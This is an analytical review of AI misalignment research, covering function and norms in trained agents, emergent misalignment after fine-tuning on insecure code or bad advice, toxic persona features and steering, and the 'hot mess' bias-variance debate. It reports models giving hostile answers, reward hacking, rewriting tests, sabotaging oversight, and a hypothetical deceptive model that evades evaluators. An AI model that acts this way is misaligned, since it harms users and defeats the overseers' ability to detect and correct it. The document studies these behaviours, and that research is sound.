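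The comparison with evolution supports the opposite view. Hearts persisted because animals with good hearts had more offspring. Yet biologists say the heart's function is to pump blood, which is how it helped those animals reproduce, rather than reproduction itself. If reward is the counterpart of reproduction, the corresponding function is to get tests to pass. But the food pellet in the lever example is also something the animal needs, whereas reward in training is only a number the software uses to adjust the weights, so the example doesn't clearly show which comparison is right.

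The reward description also has an awkward result for any agent that people use after its training. The agent may no longer receive rewards, and then nothing it did would perform its function, even if it fixed every bug. It would resemble the peppered moth on a sooty tree, whose wings were sound but no longer hid it.

The CoinRun agent shows that a correct reward does not remove the difficulty. Its training favoured reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level equally, so either could be its function. When the agent runs past a coin in a new place and reaches the end of the level, it malfunctions if its function is to reach the coin but works perfectly if its function is to reach the end. Defining misalignment by two standards therefore gives no clear answer in the best-known example of a misaligned goal.

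Developers can investigate a model's history far better than biologists can investigate a frog's. Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, repeat and alter a model's training with precision. They could search the records for cases in which the tests passed but the model received no reward, or repeat the training with more such cases and see what the new model learned. This could rule out some descriptions of the model's function. But if two effects always occurred together during the original training, a second run would show what a different history produces, not which effect gave the first model its function. Testing the finished model would not settle the question either, because tests show what the model now tends to do, while on a historical theory its function depends on how it came about.

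An agent that makes a typing error, leaves the test file unreadable and gives up has still failed under all three descriptions. Training may therefore set a definite standard for familiar situations but leave open what counts as success in unfamiliar ones. This is a serious limitation, because people who worry about misalignment mostly worry about unfamiliar situations.

### Whether a learning machine can set norms

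So far the standard has come from a training process that people designed. In *Perspectives on algorithmic normativities*, Grosman and Reigeluth (2019) make the stronger claim that some learning machines help create norms as well as follow them. They reject the traditional contrast, which Canguilhem also drew, between organisms that establish their own norms and machines that follow norms set from outside.

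The argument for this view begins with a system that mostly follows norms set by others. Engineers in a European research project wanted to detect threats to nuclear sites. They acted out threatening and harmless behaviour in an empty field, recorded it with several kinds of sensor, and labelled the recordings by hand. They then trained the system by comparing its classifications with these labels and correcting the differences. The engineers created the norm and expected the system to follow it.

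A system that recommends videos or films has no such list of right answers. It learns from what users watch, which depends partly on its earlier recommendations. Engineers choose how to measure success and limit how far the system can vary, but they don't decide which films people should like, and they often can't explain a particular recommendation even afterwards. Grosman and Reigeluth conclude that the system is a "social partner" in producing cultural tastes.

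This leads them to separate error from errancy. An error is a correctable departure from a norm, while errancy is unexpected behaviour that may express a different norm. They ask what it would mean for a recommendation to be false when it helps form the taste by which people will judge it. They want engineers to leave systems more room for unexpected behaviour, because some of it may be valuable.

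This account describes the feedback between users and machines well, but it doesn't show that the machine institutes a norm. For a norm to exist, it must be possible to get something wrong, and changing what happens later is not enough for that. A river changes the shape of its bed, which then changes how the river flows, but no way of flowing becomes correct, however long this continues.

Suppose a recommender starts to favour ten-minute videos, and video makers lengthen theirs in response. So far, they have only a new habit and a reason to adopt it. If viewers then begin to complain that a three-minute video is too short, and its maker apologises, a norm has appeared. The recommender helped to cause the norm, but only the viewers and makers treat short videos as failures. Manganini's faulty traffic lights also helped to bring about a new norm among pedestrians, but nobody would say that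 the lights had set it.

Grosman and Reigeluth's own description of norms supports this objection. They write that people typically create social norms in response to a shared experience of a problem or conflict, and that unexpected behaviour can help to start a norm if it is "attributed value and attended to". In the recommender's case, it seems to be people who find a situation problematic and attribute the value.

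They could answer that the norm comes from the whole activity, since they explicitly treat behaviour as part of a wider social activity in which people and machines respond to each other, not as something that belongs to individuals. On that reading, it would be misleading to say how much of the norm comes from the viewers and how much from the recommender. This is a reasonable way to study how tastes change, but it means that the norm belongs to the whole activity and is not the machine's own.

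A recommender would come closer to setting a norm if it treated users' departures from a pattern it had established as mistakes. It might, for instance, detect that users had ignored its suggestions, distinguish this from a change in their tastes, and steer them back to the pattern. Training that only updates the system to match users' most recent behaviour instead discards the old pattern as soon as behaviour changes.

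### Functions without interests

Even a machine that corrected departures in this way would not necessarily recognise a norm. A kidney helps to correct the balance of salt in the blood without representing the right amount. To recognise a norm, a system must be able to represent what the norm requires and treat that as a reason for acting. Training could give a system this ability, but the fact that the system has a function does not show that training has done so.

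METR's questions to o3 illustrate the difference. When o3 answered that its plan went against the user's intention, it showed that it could apply the user's norm. If training had favoured taking answers from the scoring system, the plan would have satisfied the norm from training, and o3 could have acted on that norm without being able to state it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say that their argument does not address whether language models understand anything or have mental properties, and they do not claim that the models know what truth is. Goldstein and Levinstein do ask whether models have beliefs and desires. They think that this requires stable tendencies to act as well as internal representations, and they find the evidence for such tendencies suggestive but inconclusive.

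One reason they give for caring about the answer is that satisfying or frustrating a being's desires is one way of making its life better or worse. Having a function does not give something interests of that kind. The kitten's visual connections have a function, and cutting enough of them would harm the kitten, but it would not harm the connections themselves. If retraining stops a model from tampering, the model loses a behaviour that its earlier training favoured. Whether that is bad for the model depends on whether it has interests, and its training history does not settle that.

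People also have no reason to protect a behaviour just because it has a function. Garson says that the norms in his theory have nothing to do with values or ethics, and that calling functions normative means only that malfunction is possible. He mentions a conjecture that natural selection maintains psychopathy, or some of its features, at a low level in the human population because a lack of empathy is an advantage while it is rare. If the conjecture is right, that lack of empathy has a function, but a treatment that restored empathy would still be good even though it interfered with that function.

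## Whether misaligned behaviour forms a distinct state inside language models

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code sometimes leads it to give hostile answers, even though the code teaches nothing about violence or dictators. These answers can help test whether misalignment is more than a collection of separate errors. If it isn't, a model that learns to write insecure code should do that and otherwise behave as before. If misalignment is a distinct state, bad training on one subject should spread to others, the various bad answers should have a common cause inside the model, and they should appear and disappear together. A model could meet some of these conditions and not others. For instance, bad behaviour might spread without a common cause if fine-tuning disturbs many unrelated parts of the network at once.

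### Training on insecure code

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers included telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and calling for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

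How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. They had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein point out, so 6% is the better estimate of how far the effect spread.

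Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same vulnerable code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the hostile answers. It seems to matter whether the examples imply that the assistant is deceiving its user or helping a teacher.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast without fine-tuning. When a prompt included eight pieces of harmful financial advice as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. With harmful sports advice, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%.

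The educational control does not work in every model, however. When Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

Training on other subjects produces the effect too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

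Wang and colleagues got the same result when they trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a scoring program that rewarded inaccurate answers. Since a reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the model already represents it.

But models differ greatly in how readily they change. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

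Δ = (*r*_after − *r*_before)/(1 − *r*_before),

where *r* is the share of answers that show it. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because it uses half of the remaining room. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. They suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached too few parts of the Qwen model to change it. Edward Turner and colleagues had found in 2025 that among Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialised for coding, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026).

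When broad misalignment occurs, it can appear after the model has learned most of the coding task, which is why stopping training early often prevented it in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. On average, their models had learned 93% of the task by the last saved copy that showed no detectable broad misalignment. This suggests that the hostile answers are not just the coding habit spreading to other topics, although a small early shift towards misalignment could have gone undetected.

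### Features that turn misalignment up and down

Researchers look for a common cause of misaligned behaviours in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. At each layer, these numbers form a long vector, and a direction in the space of such vectors can correspond to something recognisable. In Claude, for example, one direction corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

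Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features out of a very large set, each with its own direction. Theirs had 2.1 million features, which it had learned from a sample of the text on which GPT-4o was first trained. They recorded the activations of the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction *d* to the activations *h*:

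*h*_new = *h* + α*d*.

If a feature contributes to misalignment, strengthening it should make the original model misbehave, and weakening it should make the misaligned model behave better. Ten features stood out on this test. Wang and colleagues call the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Some of the reasoning models also referred to personas of this kind in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona.

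The effect was also easy to reverse, since further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely. This fits the idea that the insecure-code training had selected a character the model could already play, but it would also fit some other kind of shallow change.

Steering is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed as a result. It still does not show that there is only one misaligned state. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). In one of them, Gemma 2, the three strongest features each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt: declarations of world domination, lectures on how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation.

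Two of their findings are weaker evidence against the persona explanation than they appear. The first is that only 7 to 27% of features changed their activity. That range includes changes after harmless as well as harmful fine-tuning, so it does not measure misalignment. The second is that most of the features that changed most had no apparent connection with alignment, and tracked things like the structure of a prompt or a conversation. This is unsurprising, because fine-tuning changes many things that have nothing to do with morals, and it matters more which changes affect behaviour.

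On that question, their results support Wang and colleagues. They selected 126 features for steering because their descriptions suggested something like manipulation or a jailbreak (an attempt to make a model ignore its restrictions), and 25 of these caused misalignment. Randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. How much a feature had changed in training did not predict how well it worked for steering, so looking for the features that changed most is a poor way to find the cause.

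Suppressing the features that caused misalignment did not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest such feature failed to repair models trained on different subjects. This suggests that misaligned models do not all enter exactly the same state.

### A shared direction and a disputed jump

Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. Instead of altering all of a model's weights, they trained an adapter, a small addition to the frozen original. In the simplest version, the adapter changes one weight matrix by the product of two vectors, *b* and *a*. For any input *x*, its contribution is then

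Δ*Wx* = *b*(*a* · *x*),

which is always a multiple of the same vector *b*. An adapter that can push the activations in only one direction was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They also reported an abrupt transition during training, when the direction of the adapter suddenly changed.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in the activations of models trained separately on different subjects, and used a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. Nadaf later measured the similarity between three of Turner's models, which were trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models scored 0.90 on an index of the extent to which training had moved their activations in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

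The resemblance may extend to individual components of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on each of the same three subjects. They ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between words, by how far each pushed the original model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.001 shared heads (5³/368²).

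When they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output, misaligned answers fell:

| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is good evidence for a partly shared cause, but the final test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also used the medical model's answers to find the misaligned direction in each of the three models, which could make the models look more alike than they are. Much of the medical model's misalignment remained, so these heads are not its only source.

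The evidence for an abrupt transition has held up less well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They calculated the cosine of the angle between *v*_{t−5} − *v*_t and *v*_{t+5} − *v*_t, where *v*_t is the adapter's vector at step *t*. The cosine is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it reverses direction. It spiked at about step 200 of the first round, but not when they trained the model back to good behaviour, although the model's answers improved within about 40 examples. A sudden turn in the adapter's vector is therefore not a reliable sign that behaviour has changed.

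At first the retrained model also seemed unaffected by further bad advice. But this depended on the good answers being much longer than the bad ones. With the lengths matched, the model became misaligned again. Nadaf replies that Rao and colleagues wrote those long answers themselves, so the problem does not affect the earlier experiments. This seems right for the original effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced, but their warning about how quickly models appear to recover still applies.

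### A persona that exists before the training

Any direction found by comparing a misaligned model with the original might be a result of the training rather than a cause of the behaviour. Nadaf therefore looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

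Repeating this with many answers gave a set of four directions for each of four subjects. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, while random sets would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Writing style does not explain most of this overlap, because the shared persona directions overlapped by only 0.182 with the directions that separate writing styles.

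Nadaf then removed the persona directions *u*_i from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning:

*h*_new = *h* − Σ (*h* · *u*_i)*u*_i.

Removing the persona directions from the model that had harmful training reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing random directions instead left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers 45.4% of the time at the highest strength that left its answers coherent.

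Nadaf uses these results to decide between two explanations. The first is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about what sort of author it is imitating, and its answers change everywhere because they all depend on the same representation of that author. The second is that training on the narrow task pushes the weights in directions that happen to affect other behaviour too. The second explanation is closer to the view that misalignment is an accumulation of errors, though it allows the errors to spread.

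The removal and addition experiments favour the first explanation, but with the persona directions removed, the model also did not learn to give bad advice in its training subject. This is an important weakness because, as Nadaf acknowledges, the procedure may have stopped the model from representing any bad character, or any character at all. Removing the directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the directions are probably not the whole cause.

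Other results are harder to reconcile with a simple persona switch. In the first step of training, harmless conversation pushed the model slightly more towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model that had already had assistant training, so they do not show whether the persona came from human text or from that later training.

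### Blurred personas

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that emergent misalignment partly consists of the fine-tuned model becoming worse at keeping characters apart, which may occur alongside a shift to a darker persona. To test this, the researchers asked models to play 100 characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code.

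The characters also became less consistent. Across four model families, consistency, defined as one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers, fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code, which means the spread quadrupled. It also fell by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the loss came from fine-tuning in general.

Inside one of the models, the researchers counted how many directions the differences between characters occupied, using the participation ratio

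PR = (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the amount of variation along direction *i*. It equals *n* if the variation is spread evenly over *n* directions. At the last layer it was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, and the fall was about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a point.

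If blurring were the main cause, emergent misalignment would be closer to a loss of ability than to the competent pursuit of something else. The moral ratings give this some support. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played a toxic character, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. But the models' general knowledge stayed about the same, and blurred characters should produce muddled answers, which does not explain why so many are malicious. The blurring seems more likely to accompany the hostile answers than to cause them.

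### Whether the bad behaviours change together

If misaligned behaviours always switched on together, models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers should misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at identical rates. In 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours they scored differed by more than 0.20. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive, with a score of 0.425, while none of its other scores exceeded 0.07. A single underlying state could still produce different behaviours in different models, as one illness can cause different symptoms in different people.

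This is the strongest evidence against a single state that produces all the misaligned behaviours at once. The behaviours still don't look like separate errors, because the overall rate correlated strongly with the average change across all eight (0.84). Some of the differences could also come from comparing different models, each of which might have its own version of the state. The results suggest several related tendencies that often increase together.

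*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question was from the average training prompt. This distance predicted how malicious the answers to each question would be after fine-tuning, as one would expect if the model were generalising from its examples in the ordinary way. Asking a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, so the harmful training did not simply activate the same persona for every question.

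The spread of bad behaviour can also be avoided. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites earlier work that kept the behaviour narrow by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for shifting the model's output probabilities away from the original model's. A model can therefore learn to give bad advice on one subject without changing its behaviour on every other subject, even if the broad change is often easier to learn in ordinary fine-tuning.

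### A distinct state can come in degrees

In Nadaf's experiment, rising doses of the persona directions produced misaligned answers at rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. This gradual increase need not favour the gap view, because a distinct condition with a single cause can vary in degree, as drunkenness does. Evidence that the various misaligned behaviours respond to unrelated causes would count against a distinct state.

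A sudden rise in the rate of misaligned answers isn't proof of a distinct state either, just as the shape of a curve can't by itself settle whether a medical condition differs in kind. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if another model scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the average falls steadily from 60 to 50, 40 and 30. The share of answers counted as misaligned then shoots up from 0.1% to 2.3%, 16% and 50%, even though the underlying change is even.

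### Whose persona it is, and whether it arises in ordinary training

Even a clear persona inside the model would not by itself give the model norms of its own. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for the ones that most strongly activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. When an actor plays a villain badly, the standards he fails to meet come from the script and the audience. Similarly, a kind answer from a model in its toxic persona would be out of character by standards that come from human writing.

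It is also unclear how much of this applies to models that nobody deliberately trained on harmful examples. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villainous web pages themselves, with only light reformatting, no more than 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. When they instead used questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages, the figure rose to 10.4%, and far fewer answers were incoherent. The standard experiments use synthetic text like this, so they may overstate the danger of training on ordinary human writing.

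Reward hacking is a more realistic route to emergent misalignment, since it can arise without anyone choosing harmful examples. Domingues and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found emergent misalignment after reward hacking in a company's actual training process. Wang and colleagues did not find broad misalignment in a model that had learned to hack rewards on real coding tasks, but the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. An agent that learns to rewrite tests could therefore become less trustworthy in its other work without giving the hostile answers that researchers usually check for.

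## Whether AI failures are consistent or scattered

An agent that has learned to rewrite tests might do it whenever a bug is hard, or it might rewrite the tests on one run, delete a random file on the next and fix the bug on the third. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that the best-known fears about misalignment assume the first pattern, in which a very intelligent system consistently pursues one wrong goal. He observed that people are intelligent too, but often undermine their own aims and change their objectives. He called this being "a hot mess" and suggested that advanced AI might fail in the same way.

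In January 2026, Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether a model's failures are consistent or scattered. Their measure is a number, as in the gap view, but they use it to distinguish two kinds of failure. They think consistent failures resemble the pursuit of a wrong goal and scattered ones resemble industrial accidents.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

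To apply the measure, an evaluator gives a model the same question many times and compares the answers with a target. Bias is the distance between the target and the model's average answer. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. With squared distances,

error = bias² + variance,

and error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

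Suppose a question has four options and the first is right. The evaluator can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. Three models with different habits would score as follows:

| Habit | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
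| Always picks the second option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the three wrong options | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Picks evenly among all four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/2 |

The second model's bias² is (0 − 1)² + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3. Most of its error counts as bias because it never gives the right answer, even though it gives each of the three wrong answers equally often.

Averaging several answers reduces only the variance. If the third model answered three times and the evaluator averaged the results, the variance would fall to 0.25 and the error-incoherence to 1/4. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They add that averaging is often impractical for agents, which usually cannot undo their actions and try again.

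Error-incoherence also distinguishes the two maintenance agents that had the same regret. The erratic agent's error on each job is 0.05, of which bias² accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025, so its error-incoherence is 0.95. The log-deleting agent's error-incoherence is 0 because it does the same thing every time it repeats a job.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. They used GPQA (scientific reasoning), MMLU (general knowledge), 500 coding tasks from SWE-bench, and a set of safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. They analysed most of the multiple-choice results with a formula based on logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave similar patterns.

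Their most robust finding is that errors become more scattered as models reason for longer or take more actions. When they sorted questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on the science questions, the coding tasks and the safety questions. The safety results are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend. In one example, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

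One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, called the paper's result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can be consistent, and failing more often lowers error-incoherence if nothing else changes. With squared error, a model that is right 90% of the time and otherwise guesses evenly among three wrong options has an error-incoherence of 0.93. If it is right only 40% of the time, its error-incoherence is 0.6.

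Difficulty could still explain the trend in some other way, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. They split each question's answers at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the answers with more reasoning were considerably more scattered. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the long answers came from harder questions. It does not show that longer reasoning causes the scatter, because a long argument may make more of the options look plausible, whichever model is answering.

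Developers can also set a larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to go back and correct itself.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some further support. Among agents that failed, 0.43% of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words contradicted themselves, compared with 1.54% in the group with the next fewest. However, the reasoning words counted included contrasting words such as "but", which an explanation that argues both ways is likely to contain anyway.

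### Larger models

The effect of model size depends on the task. When Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on MMLU, the larger models' errors were less scattered on questions that needed little reasoning and more scattered on those that needed the most, though the second trend was noisy. RobertM objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the second result. In the Gemma 3 models, errors became less scattered with size on four of five groups of MMLU questions and slightly more scattered only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the errors of more intelligent systems were clearly more scattered in two of the three settings that the paper highlights.

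Those two settings are the least like ordinary use of a language model. One is a 2023 survey in which four people listed 60 organisms, well-known humans, institutions and AI models. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six more by coherence, and the more intelligent entries tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests that intelligent things operate in more varied surroundings than something like an amoeba, which can't do enough different things to look inconsistent, so people see more varied behaviour and mistake it for incoherence.

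In the other setting, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks ranged from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

That is a lot to infer from this experiment. The networks always did the same thing from the same starting point, so the variance came from comparing 4,096 starting points, not from repeated runs. RobertM adds that a small network stops short of the lowest point because it can't get there, not because it is aiming somewhere else. The training also contained no rival goal that the networks could have learned instead, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Hägele and colleagues' revised summary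 calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better.

### What the measure counts as consistent

The first version of the paper called the measure "incoherence". RobertM argues that this misleads readers, because in ordinary English an incoherent agent is a muddled one. In RobertM's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it hardly ever fails. One author agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Sohl-Dickstein still thinks such a model would be relatively good news, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary from run to run.

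That reply does not account for how the measure treats rare failures. When a test has only two outcomes and a model fails with probability *q*, its error is *q*, its bias² is *q*² and its variance is *q*(1 − *q*). Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *q*, whatever causes the failures. GPT-6 Astra took harmful actions in 29.2% of the AI Security Institute's simulations. If every run carried the same risk, it would score about 0.71, and most of its error would count as scatter. A model with a rate of 90% would score 0.1. The difference reflects how often the models attack, not whether they pursue a goal competently once they begin an attack.

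Bias is not good evidence of a wrong goal either. A model that is wrong about a point of chemistry may choose the same wrong option 30 times out of 30. RobertM distinguishes this lack of ability from a lack of propensity, much as Carlsmith distinguishes incompetence from bad objectives. Sohl-Dickstein found the distinction confusing, since inability can itself give a model a tendency to behave in a certain way. It can, but teaching the model the right chemistry would remove that tendency. Teaching more facts to an agent that knowingly rewrites tests might not stop it, because it may already have all the facts it needs.

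Bias also depends on the chosen target, so an agent that always rewrites the tests has none if the target is passing tests. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part is the model's average departure from its training objective, and the second is how far that objective is from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their own tasks, but they worry that it could be the larger part where developers train on badly chosen objectives. Their results therefore give no reason to expect less reward hacking, and they conclude that research on it has become relatively more important.

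A consistent goal can also produce varied actions. Suppose an agent makes the tests pass on every run without fixing the bug, sometimes by editing the test file and sometimes by changing the program that runs it. An evaluator who records whether the bug is fixed will find a consistent failure, while one who compares the edits will find a scattered one. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues did something similar to comparing the edits. They measured how much the answers differed as text and had no target from which to calculate bias.

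*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found harmless inconsistency in 1,140 runs by six models. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details, and this variation did not predict whether they succeeded. Some goals require variation. As a commenter on RobertM's post points out, the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, so an evaluator who recorded only the moves would think a perfect player was inconsistent.

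### Mistakes within a long task

Answering a quiz question 30 times is different from working on one task for days, and even the coding tasks were limited to one hour and 250 messages. In a long task, it also matters whether an agent's mistakes within a single run are connected, which error-incoherence does not measure.

The evidence is mixed. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested 15 models on computer tasks and measured how much one failed check raised the chance of another. On tasks of up to nine steps, a failed check significantly raised that chance in 11 of the models. On tasks of 12 or more steps, the chance was only 0.99 to 1.06 times what would be expected if failures were unrelated. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), by contrast, agents that had made a first mistake never recovered in 69.5% of runs, and in 72.6% they kept acting without correcting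 it. These figures rely on language models as judges, and the two studies used different tasks and measures. A persistent mistake also need not involve a wrong goal. For example, an agent that misreads a file name may keep using the wrong name until the end.

Scattered failures are easier to catch than consistent ones. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. When a model followed at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs on a question, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it followed four or more. A developer can therefore run a task several times and distrust the result if the runs disagree. Consistent failures pass this check, so the failures that reach users may be more consistent than the ones researchers see in testing.

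Training could have a similar effect. Sohl-Dickstein argues that AI companies try to reduce errors overall and put no meaningful pressure on the balance between bias and variance. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes fine-tuning that significantly reduced variation in agents' behaviour by rewarding consistency. The paper also notes that agents can fail consistently, so if companies adopt such training, error-incoherence could decrease without the agents becoming better aligned.

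### From test questions to future accidents

Hägele and colleagues predict a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They argue in part that only a tiny share of all possible systems would act to achieve a fixed goal. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the comparison and says his point is that every such property takes work to produce. But companies are doing that work, because an agent that loses track of its goal isn't much use for long tasks.

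A commenter on RobertM's post gives a better argument for the prediction. If a model's abilities carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do, it should competently pursue the wrong thing in those situations, and its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against that kind of misalignment. The commenter also thinks a fair summary of the paper would call its results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

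The evidence is even weaker for a model that hides its aims. RobertM notes that such a model would seem friendly while researchers were measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a deceptive model would achieve a consistent unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. The definition would classify them that way, but evaluators can calculate bias only from behaviour they have observed. A model that waited for a rare opportunity would pass their tests, as the log-deleting agent does on a test set with no log jobs.

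In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) gives regulators another reason not to rely on the prediction. She warns of "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers may stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually becoming less accurate. Kinne, who founded a venture to detect such drift, treats it as a third kind of failure. Strictly speaking, it is bias, and the measure would detect it if somebody kept the target up to date. But a hospital that checked its model against last year's answers would miss it.

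*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes studying why agents fail as well as how consistently they fail. An agent may lose sight of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or give the wrong weight to its values. Researchers could repeat failed runs with the instruction restated just before the decision, then with a prompt to seek more information, and attribute only the remaining failures to the agent's values. The post gives no results, but researchers would learn more about misalignment from this experiment than from the variance in agents' failures.

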